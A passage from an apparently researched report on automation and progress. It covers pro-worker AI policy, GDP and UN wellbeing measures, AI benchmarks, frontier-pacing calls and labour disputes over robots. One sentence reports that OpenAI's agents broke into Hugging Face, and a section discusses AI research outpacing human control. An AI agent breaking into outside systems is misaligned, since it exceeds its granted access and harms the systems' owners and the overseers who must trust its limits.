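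Robots are unlikely to have caused the ageing, and Acemoglu and Restrepo used birth rates from decades earlier to rule out other explanations, such as migrants moving to booming countries. Barnett and colleagues could still accept these findings, because no country avoided robots, even though Germany and Japan got them sooner and in greater numbers. The study shows that circumstances change the pace and extent of automation, but not that a government can steer it on purpose.

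Taxes are closer to a deliberate choice. A 2020 study by Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labour at about 25 to 33 percent, but equipment and software at only about 5 percent after the 2017 tax reform. At a 30 percent rate, a firm must spend $143 for a worker to keep $100, compared with $105 for the owner of software taxed at 5 percent to keep the same amount. A firm can therefore save money by automating a task even when a person does it more cheaply before tax. Using a model, the study estimated that correcting this bias toward automation would raise employment by about 4 percent, but no government has tried this.

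Governments also steer technology when they are the customer. Acemoglu and colleagues point to a 2009 American law that paid hospitals to adopt electronic health records and later penalised those that did not. The share of hospitals using them rose from about a tenth to nearly all in less than a decade. The episode is stronger evidence that governments can steer technology than that they steer it well, because many doctors have complained about the typing ever since.

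### The pro-worker proposal

Acemoglu and colleagues want governments to use this power to favour what they call pro-worker AI. They define pro-worker technologies as those "that make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities", where "capabilities" means skills rather than Sen's sets of possible lives. They divide new technology into five kinds and take most of their examples from an electrician's work.

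| Kind of technology | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Could rise or fall | About the same |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster electric stripper | Could rise or fall | About the same |
| Automation | A robot that installs cable | Falls | Falls |
| Expertise-levelling | A blood oximeter, which lets a technician take a reading that once needed a laboratory | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts | Could rise or fall |
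| Task-creating | Ethernet and fibre optics, which need new kinds of wiring | Rises | Rises |

A better tool lets each electrician install more cable, but if the price of installation then falls faster than the amount of work grows, electricians as a group can earn less. Acemoglu and colleagues count only task-creating technology as unambiguously pro-worker, since it creates work that needs new expertise and doesn't compete with anyone's existing job. They rely on the same history of displacement and new tasks that Acemoglu and Restrepo measured.

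They illustrate the differences with three imaginary AI tools for aircraft mechanics. The United States had 161,000 of these mechanics in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. The Automator uses a camera on a hard hat to give instructions that anybody with a screwdriver could follow. Airlines would no longer have a reason to pay for training, so mechanics' pay would fall even if airlines hired more of them. The Assistant helps trained mechanics diagnose rare faults, does their paperwork and speeds up their learning. It could hurt the most experienced mechanics, though, because novices could do some of their work. Liftoff trains mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a field with almost no existing workers to undercut.

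All three tools would be used to maintain aircraft or spacecraft. Acemoglu and colleagues think policy could influence an airline's choice between the Automator and the Assistant because that choice would depend on wages, safety rules and what software companies offered.

Similar software can sometimes help workers or control them, depending on how an employer uses it. Acemoglu and colleagues describe an assistant that gives cleaners with disabilities instructions, answers their questions and checks their work. Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses some of its delivery drivers through an app. Acemoglu and colleagues suspect that the technology is much the same, and admit that they can't say whether employers will end up using the cleaners' assistant for surveillance too. In another case, a Chinese delivery company added a tool that turns speech into text and back, so that couriers with impaired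 hearing could phone customers. These couriers' ratings had been worse than other couriers', but the gap closed after the company added the tool.

Acemoglu and colleagues blame three things for what they see as too much automation. Firms and developers have bad incentives; for example, managers can capture rents by making workers replaceable. Large AI companies have built their business around selling automation, and start-ups that hope to sell to them follow. And many computer scientists see building a machine that outdoes people at everything as their field's highest goal. The evidence for this excess is thin. Acemoglu and colleagues rely on anecdote and say that no authoritative estimate exists of how much AI investment goes to automation.

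They propose nine policies. Governments would promote pro-worker AI in health care and education, where they already pay much of the cost, hire their own AI experts, fund research on tools that work well with people, and run prize competitions for developers. They would also even out the taxes on labour and software, enforce competition law, give workers a say in how firms use AI, protect people whose expertise companies copy to train AI, and loosen the licensing rules that reserve some tasks for certain professions.

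### Gans's objection

The economist Joshua Gans objects to the definition before he discusses the policies. Expertise commands high pay because few people have it, so a tool that spreads a skill tends to lower its price. Acemoglu and colleagues want technology to expand the skill and raise its price at once. Gans argues that his own job, teaching, is an expertise-levelling technology because it lets more people do what only a few could do before. Scribes lost their advantage when reading became common, but nobody calls universal schooling bad for workers.

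Acemoglu and colleagues can reply that they called expertise-levelling ambiguous, not bad, and that they say technologies outside their definition of "pro-worker" are not necessarily undesirable. But the definition still gives some odd results. Ride-hailing apps let people drive passengers without learning the streets or buying a taxi licence, yet Acemoglu and colleagues do not count this as pro-worker, because it cut the pay of existing drivers. By their figures, average earnings in the occupation fell from 67 percent of the national average in 2000 to 55 percent in 2018, while the number of drivers grew from about 289,000 to 780,000.

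Multiplying the two gives taxi drivers' total earnings, which equaled those of 194,000 average American workers in 2000 and 429,000 in 2018. This increase overstates the newcomers' gain, since some would have earned a similar amount elsewhere, but most of them presumably chose driving because it beat their alternatives. As in the larger argument over definitions of progress, anyone proposing to help workers has to specify which workers, and whether the goal is to raise the pay of each expert or the total paid to everybody.

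Governments tax pollution because factories don't otherwise pay for the damage they do. Gans also could find no similar flaw in the price of AI to justify the nine policies, and he dismisses them as things that Acemoglu and colleagues would like anyway.

AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) adds that planners can't know which inventions will create work. Cash machines seemed likely to abolish bank tellers, but they made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more and kept tellers to serve customers. The example is a little out of date, because the number of American tellers has fallen steeply since about 2010, when customers began banking on their phones. But that decline supports the paper's point, because it makes prediction look even harder.

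It is fair to ask what the market failure is, and two of the answers are good. The tax code makes some otherwise unprofitable automation profitable, and firms can gain by destroying rents even when the economy loses. Gans is right that the remedies are only loosely connected to the causes. Tax reform follows directly from the tax bias. Research grants and prizes fit the claim that big companies' habits hold back other kinds of tool, but only if those habits are a mistake. None of the nine policies deals directly with rents, although a stronger voice for workers might help. Two of them conflict, because protecting people's expertise from copying keeps it scarce, while loosening licensing makes it less scarce.

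The case for removing the tax bias therefore holds despite Gans's criticism, and removing it doesn't require officials to guess which tools will help. Schools and hospitals can also ask for tools that their staff find useful, since somebody has to decide what public money buys. A general programme for sorting AI into pro-worker and other kinds is much harder to defend, partly because the same software can be either.

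### Slowing down in 2026

Since July 2026, many employees of leading AI companies have signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement does not call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. The signatories fear that AI systems that do AI research could soon improve faster than people can understand or control them. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports the number of signatures on the first day, and the programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories include Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

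In this report's terms, the signatories want society to be able to choose how fast machines take over AI research. They say it can't yet do so because of competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position with a standard puzzle in game theory. Suppose two companies each score 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 1. Each company scores higher by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and score 2, although both would prefer 3.

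Barnett and colleagues can take this as support, since nobody in the example can stop alone. But a rule that binds both companies would get them to 3. For the rule to work, each company must be able to check what the other is doing, and the rule must also cover companies in other countries. Meeting these conditions may be very hard, but that is a practical difficulty rather than a law of history.

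Governments and companies had already shown that they could briefly slow the development and release of AI models. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar abilities. Axios reported that OpenAI also paused some of its work on new models after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra in early September, so the pause did not hold back its products for long.

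The same month, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for AI models to improve more slowly so that work on the risks could catch up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf agrees that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable. He also notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, called for the slowdown.

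Congress has moved more slowly. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, reports that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI development by September, but that the process might not be quick. At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for legislation and argued that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of those who build and govern it. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside his company.

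So far, governments have delayed particular models by weeks, but nobody has shown that they can slow the whole field for years. The disputes of 2026 are about safety and speed, and no government or company involved has tried to shift AI from replacing people to helping them. Slower development could therefore still lead to the room-cleaning robot.

### Evidence that could decide it

The claim that a technology will exist sooner or later is the hardest to test, since a determinist can always say it needs more time. Researchers could make it testable by recording now which technologies promise large and quick advantages, which governments are restricting them, and when each should appear despite the restrictions. If several still didn't exist in thirty years, Barnett and colleagues' case would be much weaker.

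Claims about which tasks machines take over are easier to check. A government could equalise the taxes on labour and software in some industries, preferably chosen at random, several years before others. Researchers would then compare the tools firms bought, the patents inventors filed and the new job titles that appeared in the two groups. If firms in both groups automated the same tasks at the same rate, the tax code would matter much less than Acemoglu and colleagues think, and so would many other mild attempts to steer automation.

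Researchers also need to measure what it costs to refuse automation. For each kind of work, they could compare the cost of a person using a good tool with the cost of software alone, doing the same task to the same standard, and repeat the comparison every year. If the person's extra cost stayed at 10p a call, a society could keep its advisers if it wanted them. But if the gap kept widening in industries open to foreign competition, it would be much more accurate to describe society as a stream following a valley, with little choice over its course.

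## Who sets the measures of progress

Any experiment testing whether a society can steer automation requires somebody to decide what to record. That choice matters more once money or law depends on the result. European Union governments promise to keep their yearly deficits below 3 percent of GDP, and international lenders use national income to decide which countries may borrow at low interest rates. A finance minister who thinks progress means wider capability still has to watch GDP, because a fall in it can force cuts to schools and clinics. In this way a measure can become a working definition of progress without anybody arguing for it.

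AI companies have their own measures, called benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing AI systems. One of the best known takes its name from GDP. A company that announces each new model with a benchmark score has a strong reason to train the next one to score higher.

### The rulebook behind GDP

Countries calculate GDP according to an international rulebook, the System of National Accounts, which the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, the OECD and the European Commission maintain. Their specialists draft changes, national statistical offices comment on them, and the UN Statistical Commission, which has 24 member countries at a time, adopts the final text. In March 2025 it adopted a new version to replace the 2008 one. So the people who decide whether washing clothes at home counts as output are mostly official statisticians, and few voters know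 they exist. They have good reason to be cautious, since poor countries must be able to follow the rules too.

The 2025 version treats data as an asset, much like a machine, if a firm uses them for more than a year, so the cost of producing them counts as investment. Virgin Media O2's Lumi tool draws on millions of earlier conversations with customers. What the company spends on organising those records could add to GDP, but the hours that callers save would not.

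The new rules also subtract the value of natural resources used up from net domestic product, which is GDP minus the wear on machines and buildings. Suppose a country has a GDP of $100 billion, its machines and buildings lose $15 billion of value in a year, and it pumps out oil that was worth $4 billion in the ground. Its net domestic product would be $85 billion under the old rules and $81 billion under the new ones. GDP, the figure that ministers and journalists quote, would be $100 billion under both.

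Bizikova, Wagner and Adhikari note that the revision covers some aspects of sustainability but keeps measures beyond GDP out of the core accounts. Countries are supposed to finish adopting it by 2030. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP says that even then, much of the value of free digital services will stay outside headline GDP. The group wants the Statistical Commission to study deeper changes.

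### The United Nations looks beyond GDP

UN member states asked for other measures of progress in the 2024 Pact for the Future. In May 2025 Secretary-General António Guterres appointed 14 experts to propose them. Nora Lustig, who studies inequality, and Kaushik Basu, a former chief economist of the World Bank, chaired the group. Carol Graham, who studies happiness, edited its report, and the other members included Joseph Stiglitz and the World Bank's chief statistician. Most members were economists or statisticians, and none held a post in a trade union, a private company or an AI laboratory.

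The group heard from many people beyond its own members. It thanks economists who study life satisfaction, such as Richard Layard and Andrew Oswald, as well as statisticians, UN officials and the president of Singapore. It also ran an online survey and consulted governments and civil society. Participants asked for a small set of indicators that countries already collect, and many warned that a complicated system would leave GDP as the default.

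*Counting What Counts*, which the group published on 7 May 2026, defines progress as "equitable, inclusive, and sustainable well-being". It proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators, grouped into four parts, that governments would publish side by side without adding them up.

| Part | Number of indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles | 5 | Deaths in conflict, greenhouse gas emissions |
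| Current well-being | 14 | Household disposable income, healthy life expectancy, life satisfaction, loneliness |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Wealth share of the richest 1 percent, women's hourly pay compared with men's |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Trust in other people, young people who are not in work or education, environmental assets |

These measures draw on every rival definition of progress, and GDP would continue alongside them. Disposable income comes from the consumption view and life satisfaction from the wellbeing view. Health and reading skills are functionings, which matter to the capability view.

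The experts think AI shows why countries need several measures. They weigh the promise of much faster productivity growth against the prospect of mass unemployment and new weapons, and conclude that judging AI "by its contribution to GDP alone would be myopic". Few economists would disagree, and even Jones, whose work is measuring growth, puts a high value on avoiding the risks.

The dashboard would show some effects of automation. If many call-centre advisers lost their jobs, the rate of labour underutilisation would rise, since it covers people who want work or more hours as well as the officially unemployed. The indicator of time spent on unpaid domestic and care work would have counted the hours people spent scrubbing shirts in 1930. But no indicator records whether workers have any say over their tasks, or what share of national income they receive. A warehouse could start dictating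 workers' every movement through a headset without changing any of the 31 figures much, except perhaps life satisfaction.

The figures would also arrive late. GDP appears every three months, while several of the indicators lag by two to four years. For partner violence, the group found data for nearly 80 percent of countries, but only for 2018.

By July, Mexico had matched 21 of the 31 indicators to its own statistics, according to the United Nations (2026), and Britain was already tracking a separate set of 59 wellbeing indicators. Spain, which was guiding the talks between governments, then asked for written views and received more than 160 submissions. On 4 September it circulated an Elements Paper, a summary of what an agreement might contain. The paper proposed that governments keep political control and national statistical offices do the technical work. The measures might eventually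 influence who receives development finance, so poor countries could gain or lose money depending on which indicators are chosen.

States could not agree on a headline number. Some want none, some want a few, and some want a single index. Bizikova and colleagues had expected the General Assembly to act on the proposals in September, but the talks resumed on 10 November under Spain and Malaysia. The two countries have published a roadmap that starts with discussions of particular themes and leads to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution.

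### Thirty-one numbers and no weights

The experts failed to agree on a headline number. They admit that a dashboard can't show whether a country is better off overall when some indicators improve and others get worse, which will happen nearly every year. Even if each of the 31 indicators independently had a 90 percent chance of improving in a given year, all of them would improve together only about once in 26 years. In the other years, a government could point to the indicators that improved and its opponents to those that got worse.

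To settle such an argument, somebody has to decide how much each indicator matters. The group considered two ways of producing a single number. The simpler one starts with household income and adjusts it for inequality. The experts did not settle on a formula, but one candidate, which Sen proposed in the 1970s, multiplies average income by one minus the Gini coefficient. Suppose the reference Gini is 0.36, and one country has an average income of $40,000 and a Gini of 0.42, while another has $36,000 and 0.30. The adjusted incomes are

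$$40{,}000\times\frac{1-0.42}{1-0.36}=36{,}250\qquad\qquad 36{,}000\times\frac{1-0.30}{1-0.36}=39{,}375$$

so the poorer country comes out ahead. If full automation pushed the first country's Gini to 0.75, its average income would have to rise about 2.3 times before the adjusted figure recovered. Another measure of inequality could give a quite different answer.

The broader option would also cut a country's score for poor results in health, environmental quality or other areas. This requires a weight for each area, and the group describes several ways to choose the weights. Statisticians can derive them from patterns in the data, but that only hides the value judgement. They can weight everything equally, as the Human Development Index does with health, education and income, which is simple but arbitrary. They can also ask experts or the public, but the weights will then depend on whom they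 ask and how they word the question.

Or they can estimate the weights from surveys of life satisfaction. This adopts the wellbeing definition of progress, because health or clean air would then count only as far as it made people more satisfied. People could still disagree about which estimates to use. Suppose AI raises everybody's income by 3 percent and unemployment by 2 percentage points. The average person's life satisfaction would rise by about 0.05 points under HM Treasury's estimates of the effects of income and unemployment, but fall by a little under 0.01 points under the other set of figures from the call-centre example.

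GDP is also weighted, by market prices. A purchase counts for what the buyer pays, so people with more money have more influence on the total. People argue less about these weights mainly because nobody has to choose them each year. The main advantage of a dashboard is that it keeps losses visible. If a minister had to publish rising unemployment next to rising income, the public could see what the minister was trading away. But the minister would still decide whether the trade was worthwhile, and how to combine people's different judgements is a hard theoretical problem in itself.

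### OpenAI's definition of general intelligence

AI developers have mostly avoided the problem of weights by choosing narrower measures. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that made every worker ten times as productive but always needed a worker would not qualify. Caring for one's own children would not count as a test, since nobody pays for it. Kuznets left the same work out of national income in 1934.

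OpenAI's charter defines the systems the company is trying to build by their ability to outperform people. The company doesn't claim that outperforming people is good in itself, since its wider mission is for these systems to benefit all of humanity. But the charter defines exactly when a machine has succeeded and leaves the benefit to humanity undefined, so engineers have no recognisable target for that benefit to work towards.

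METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, cites another definition, from 1997, that required a system to be usable wherever industrial or military operations would otherwise need human intelligence. It also cites a 2023 Google DeepMind paper that sorts systems into five levels of ability. The paper rates how well a system performs separately from how much it does on its own, so a very capable assistant can score highly without replacing anyone.

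### GDPval

OpenAI's best-known economic benchmark is GDPval. *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company chose the name because it "started with the concept of Gross Domestic Product".

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of American GDP. Within each sector, it selected the mostly digital occupations with the highest total earnings, counting an occupation as digital if an AI model classified at least 60 percent of its tasks that way. The 44 selected occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, such as editing a story or revising a price quotation. The average task takes an expert seven hours.

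Patwardhan and colleagues had experts in the same occupation rank two or more pieces of finished work without telling them which came from a person. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which the experts judged its work as good as the human's or better. The best of the seven models tested, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6 percent on the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public. By spring 2026, GPT-5.4 had reached 83 percent. The judgments are partly a matter of taste, since two experts agreed with each other only 71 percent of the time.

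The tasks come with full instructions, and the model gets one attempt. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that real workers often have to work out what the task is, and that the benchmark leaves out manual work and anything that requires talking to other people. They also estimate the savings when an expert checks the model's work and redoes it if necessary, counting the expert's time only as a cost.

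The benchmark also prices each task by multiplying the hours it takes an expert by the occupation's median wage, so a seven-hour task at $50 an hour is worth $350. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to calculate how much value an AI system creates. It credits the system with the full price when its work at least equals the expert's, and subtracts the cost of running the system.

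In the earlier call centre example, the method would value the advisers' work at their wage bill of $4.0 million and subtract $1.0 million for the software, leaving $3.0 million. National output rose by that much only in the version where all 100 advisers moved straight into new jobs at the same pay. When 40 of them found no work, it rose by $1.04 million. Counting replaced wages as new value therefore assumes that the people who earned them immediately start producing something else.

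The result also depends on which experts the model is compared with. Zeinali and colleagues found that an open model, GLM 5.2, equalled or beat experts about half as often when the experts had used AI as when they had worked alone. Experts using AI also finished about 23 percent faster, which left less time for the model to save. The exact figures are somewhat doubtful because another AI model judged the work, and its judgments matched those of human experts in only 23 of 32 cases. But many professionals now use AI every day, so experts using AI are the more realistic comparison.

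### Research without researchers

In 2026 OpenAI began publishing similar figures about its own staff. The first part of *Research acceleration* (2026), from September, reports that the company's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of AI agents for every working day of human labour. Agents carry out a series of steps on their own, but people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

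The second part of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from November, focuses on work that agents finish without help. In October, agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. They did best at routine monitoring, but Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they failed 75 percent of the time at complex coding for inference (running a finished model).

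By this measure, the work improves as people intervene less. This is sensible to track for anyone worried about AI research running out of control, including the AI employees who called for a way to pace it, because they need to know how quickly machines are taking over. OpenAI argues that the law should require companies to report how quickly this is happening.

However, the share of unaided work is an incomplete measure of success. It falls when a researcher steps in to correct a mistake, which everyone would rather avoid, but also when a researcher steps in because the agent's result has suggested a better question. OpenAI says that whether to go further must depend on keeping human control, which makes human involvement a safeguard, yet it counts that involvement as a shortfall in its figures. The September post also says that several teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues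 with experiments. Attendance fell as agents took over the advice, and one team stopped holding them. This probably saved time, but nobody measured whether the researchers missed the conversations.

### JobBench

In *JobBench*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to start from workers' preferences instead of wages. They used a survey in which more than 1,500 American workers rated, from 1 to 5, how much they would like AI to take over each of their duties. The benchmark has 130 tasks from 35 occupations, including customer service representatives, the American counterparts of Virgin Media O2's advisers.

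The tasks for reporters show the difference between the two approaches. In one GDPval task, the model edits a story from an already assembled packet of sources. In the survey, reporters said they most wanted to hand over checking facts against different sources. JobBench therefore gives the agent several years of water-quality data and official guidance, and asks it to find where pollution exceeded the limits.

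The scoring is strict. Each task has about 36 yes-or-no criteria on average, linked into chains, and the agent gets credit for a chain only if it meets every criterion in it. An agent that finds the right number by a faulty method gets nothing for that chain. The task score is

$$s=\frac{\sum_r w_r z_r}{\sum_r w_r}$$

where $w_r$ is the weight of chain $r$, and $z_r$ is 1 if the agent completes the chain and 0 if it doesn't.

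In May 2026 the best of 36 combinations of model and software, Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code, scored 45.9 percent on the harder half of the tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 38.9 percent, far below its 83 percent on GDPval. Stronger models have come out since May, so these scores are probably out of date.

The gap is poor evidence that developers neglect what workers want. The two scores are on different scales, since one counts comparisons with a human's work and the other counts completed chains. The JobBench tasks are also harder, taking GPT-5.4 about 2.4 times as long. Scores were 26 to 31 points higher on the easier half, which covers the same occupations. Li and colleagues even found that, within these 35 occupations, research papers and start-ups focused more on occupations where workers wanted help and agents did badly than on those where agents already did well.

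Li and colleagues present the benchmark as an alternative to replacing people, but it only partly fits that description. They began with occupations whose workers wanted help, then ranked those occupations by total wages. As a result, the benchmark is less likely to reflect the wishes of workers in small or poorly paid occupations, even if they very much want to be rid of their paperwork.

The agent also works alone. It receives the files, has an hour, and cannot ask the reporter which towns matter to readers. If it succeeds, it has automated a person's task, though one that the person was glad to lose. The editor then decides whether the reporter spends the freed hours on better stories or loses the job. Li and colleagues warn against using the scores to decide whether AI can replace workers, but employers can read the scores too.

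### Testing people and AI together

A more direct answer is to score the person and the machine as a team. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that benchmarks steer what researchers build, so testing AI alone against people alone encourages systems that replace people. These tests also miss useful abilities, such as asking a good question or admitting uncertainty. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which improving an AI model's accuracy when working alone could make the team perform worse, because people found it harder to predict when the model would be wrong.

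They propose to measure how well the team does the task, what happens to the person, and how smoothly the person and the AI work together. Their first trial would use real software problems and four groups: developers working alone, AI working alone, developers and AI working together in real time, and developers and AI taking turns. Researchers would also test the developers without AI before and after the trial, to see whether their skills had grown or faded. The Polish colonoscopy study made a similar comparison, but only after the clinics had brought in the software.

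Testing AI with real participants costs more than running a model on a fixed set of questions, since recruiting people is far slower. Kulveit and colleagues would therefore use tests of AI alone for quick screening, simulated people for early development, and real participants only for systems close to release. They concede that simulated people show too little of the tiredness, bias and emotion of real ones. GDPval is a better reply to the objection about cost, because it shows that developers already pay for a lot of human time when they think a result matters. Its experts made nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks and spent more than an hour on each comparison, or about 2,000 hours per model.

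Human results also vary more than a machine's and are harder to reproduce. Researchers in medicine and psychology deal with this by testing the same people under several conditions and by using larger groups. A harder problem is that some people are much better than others at working with AI, so a team's score may reflect the person more than the system. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure that skill first.

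Other critics say that good collaboration is subjective, or too varied for a single test. Kulveit and colleagues answer that researchers can measure parts of it, such as how often people catch the machine's errors, and can choose different measures for different work. For a tool like Lumi, which makes suggestions but leaves the decision to a person, the test would record how often advisers ignored bad suggestions. For software that acts under supervision, it would record whether the supervisor was still paying attention after several hours.

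The remaining objections are about which field this work belongs to. Some machine-learning researchers would say it isn't really AI research, and others would say specialists in human-computer interaction already do it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that building a good partner is itself a hard technical problem. They add that the specialists' questionnaires and trained observers can't handle a public leaderboard that receives hundreds of anonymous entries.

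These replies are mostly sound, but the paper gives less support to its claim that better tests would lead to better outcomes. Researchers do chase benchmarks, but companies also buy software to save on wages, and a new leaderboard would change neither that nor the taxes that make software cheaper than people. Some developers already publish measures of how people use their systems. Anthropic classifies 52 percent of the tasks in its usage data as augmentation, up from 47 percent in 2025, though the share reflects what its customers choose to do as much as how it builds its models.

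The measures in the proposed trial could also conflict. If AI working alone fixed more software problems than either kind of team, the first measure would favour removing the developers, but their skills and sense of control might still be reasons to keep them. The company would then have to decide how much weight to give developers' skills against the number of problems fixed.

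## Who decides today, and what workers and the public want

Employers normally decide which tasks machines take over, mainly by comparing costs. Managers at Virgin Media O2 chose which broadband calls the voice agent would answer, and customers can only comment afterwards. In Britain, an employer that plans to make 20 or more people redundant at one site within 90 days must consult their representatives, but it can go ahead even if they object. American employers have similar freedom. Only about 6 percent of private-sector workers there belong to a union, and in 1981 the Supreme Court ruled that a company closing part of its business for purely economic reasons must bargain with its union over the effects, but not over the decision itself.

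Cutting costs is not one of the four definitions of progress. It often raises output, since a company that settles calls more cheaply frees people and money for other things. But automation that destroys workers' rents can raise a firm's profit while the country's output falls. The firm also has little reason to consider what a displaced adviser loses, beyond redundancy pay. The adviser bears most of that loss, and taxpayers bear some through benefits.

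Employers still need their staff to cooperate. In April 2026, Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses, and the research firm Workplace Intelligence surveyed 2,400 office workers in the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe, half of them top executives. Fortune (2026) reports that 29 percent of employees admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. The acts counted as sabotage ranged from doing bad work on purpose to pasting company information into an unapproved chatbot. Employees who used unapproved chatbots presumably like AI, though perhaps not the version their employer bought, so the share trying to stop automation was probably far below 29 percent.

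### The dockworkers' contract

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts are in a much stronger position, because their strikes can close ports from Maine to Texas. After a three-day strike in October 2024, their union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), won a contract with the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which represents shipping lines and port operators. The *Master Contract*, which runs until 30 September 2030, prohibits fully automated terminals and container-handling equipment, and defines "fully-automated" as "devoid of human interaction". It also prohibits remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, which lift containers on and off ships.

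Most other new technology has to go through a set procedure. A port operator notifies a committee with equal numbers from each side, then has 120 days to agree on staffing and training with the local union. If they fail, the committee has 30 days to settle the matter. After that, an arbitrator makes a binding decision. The process can take about seven months before arbitration. The union can later call for an independent audit of whether the technology works as the operator promised, and an operator in breach pays $10,000 a day into a dockworkers' fund.

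The contract gives less than the "full protection against automation" that Harold Daggett, president of the International Longshoremen's Association, claimed in a union statement. Except where the contract bans a machine outright, an arbitrator can settle the terms for one that the union opposes. Fortune (2025) reported that ports must hire new workers when they bring in new technology, but the contract's technology article sets a minimum number only for newly installed cranes that stack containers in the yard. Each of these cranes must have at least one operator whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time.

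A hypothetical example shows what such a rule might cost. The top basic wage has been $54 an hour since October 2026, so if one operator moves 20 containers an hour, basic pay comes to $2.70 a container. Without the rule, if one person could supervise five cranes, that would fall to 54 cents. The rule would therefore add $2.16 a container, which is tiny compared with the thousands of dollars it can cost to ship one across an ocean.

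The rules would cost far more if they made ports slower. Port operators say that American ports are falling behind automated ones such as Rotterdam and Singapore. But the International Transport Forum, a research body linked to the OECD, reported in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones, though they needed fewer workers. If the Forum is right, the contract mostly preserves jobs that operators would have automated to save on wages.

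The employers and the union decide together, and an arbitrator steps in if they can't agree. Their stated aim is to protect the workforce while improving safety, productivity, efficiency and capacity. That is roughly the output definition of progress, with a limit on whose jobs may be cut. Shippers and people who buy imported goods pay for that limit. Neither group took part in the talks, nor did young people who might want a job on the docks in 2035, after the protection runs out.

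### Hyundai and the humanoid robots

The union at Hyundai Motor, South Korea's largest carmaker, sought a similar veto in 2026 and didn't get it. In January the company announced that it would use Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, to sort parts at its plant in the US state of Georgia. According to Asia Business Daily (2026), the union replied that "not a single robot can enter the workplace" without its agreement. It said robots appeal to employers because three workers earning 100 million won each cost 300 million won a year, while a robot costs only maintenance after the company has bought it.

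Hyundai Motor plans to start using Atlas humanoid robots in 2028 and later extend them to other factories. In the yearly wage talks, the union asked for guaranteed employment and working conditions, as well as a bonus worth 30 percent of the previous year's net profit. Lee (2026) reports in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* that more than 86 percent of the union's roughly 40,000 members voted for a strike. A partial strike began on 15 July, which Yoo (2026), in *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot*, describes as the union's first over humanoid robots. On 21 August the union held its first full-day walkout in ten years.

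The two sides reached a deal four days later. Estimates of lost sales run from more than 1 trillion won to more than 2.3 trillion (roughly $0.7 billion to $1.7 billion). On the robots, Hyundai agreed to share information about new technology and to respond to industry changes jointly with its employees, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (2026). It will also hire 500 technical workers for its Korean production lines by the end of 2028, about 1.3 percent of the union's membership. None of the reported terms guarantees jobs or lets the union refuse robots.

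Hyundai Motor union members approved the agreement by 19,183 votes to 11,914, according to Choi (2026), in *Hyundai Motor union approves tentative wage agreement, with 61.55% in favor*. They voted on the whole package, which raised basic pay, gave a bonus of 400 percent of monthly pay plus 12.7 million won, and ended the company's attempts to seize union assets over damages claims. The vote therefore doesn't show how many members were content with the robot terms.

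Management still decides, and its standard is the company's survival. Hyundai said the union shared its view that robotics and AI are essential to that survival (The Korea Times, *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal*, 2026). Fear of foreign competition helps explain why the union settled for less than the dockworkers did. Dockworkers are less exposed to it because a ship bound for New York can't easily avoid an American port, while a driver can buy a Chinese car. The Korean union also has no members to call out on strike in Georgia, where the first robots will work. If robots later cut jobs in Korea, workers who joined after the deal may bear much of the losses.

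### Works councils in Germany

German law gives employees a say in new technology even where no union is strong enough to stop production. Under the Works Constitution Act, employees of a private workplace with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council, though well under half of employees have one. The employer must tell the council in good time about planned equipment and working methods and discuss the effects on staff. Since a 2021 amendment, this duty expressly covers the use of AI. The council can bring in an expert on AI at the employer's expense. The employer can usually go ahead after the discussion.

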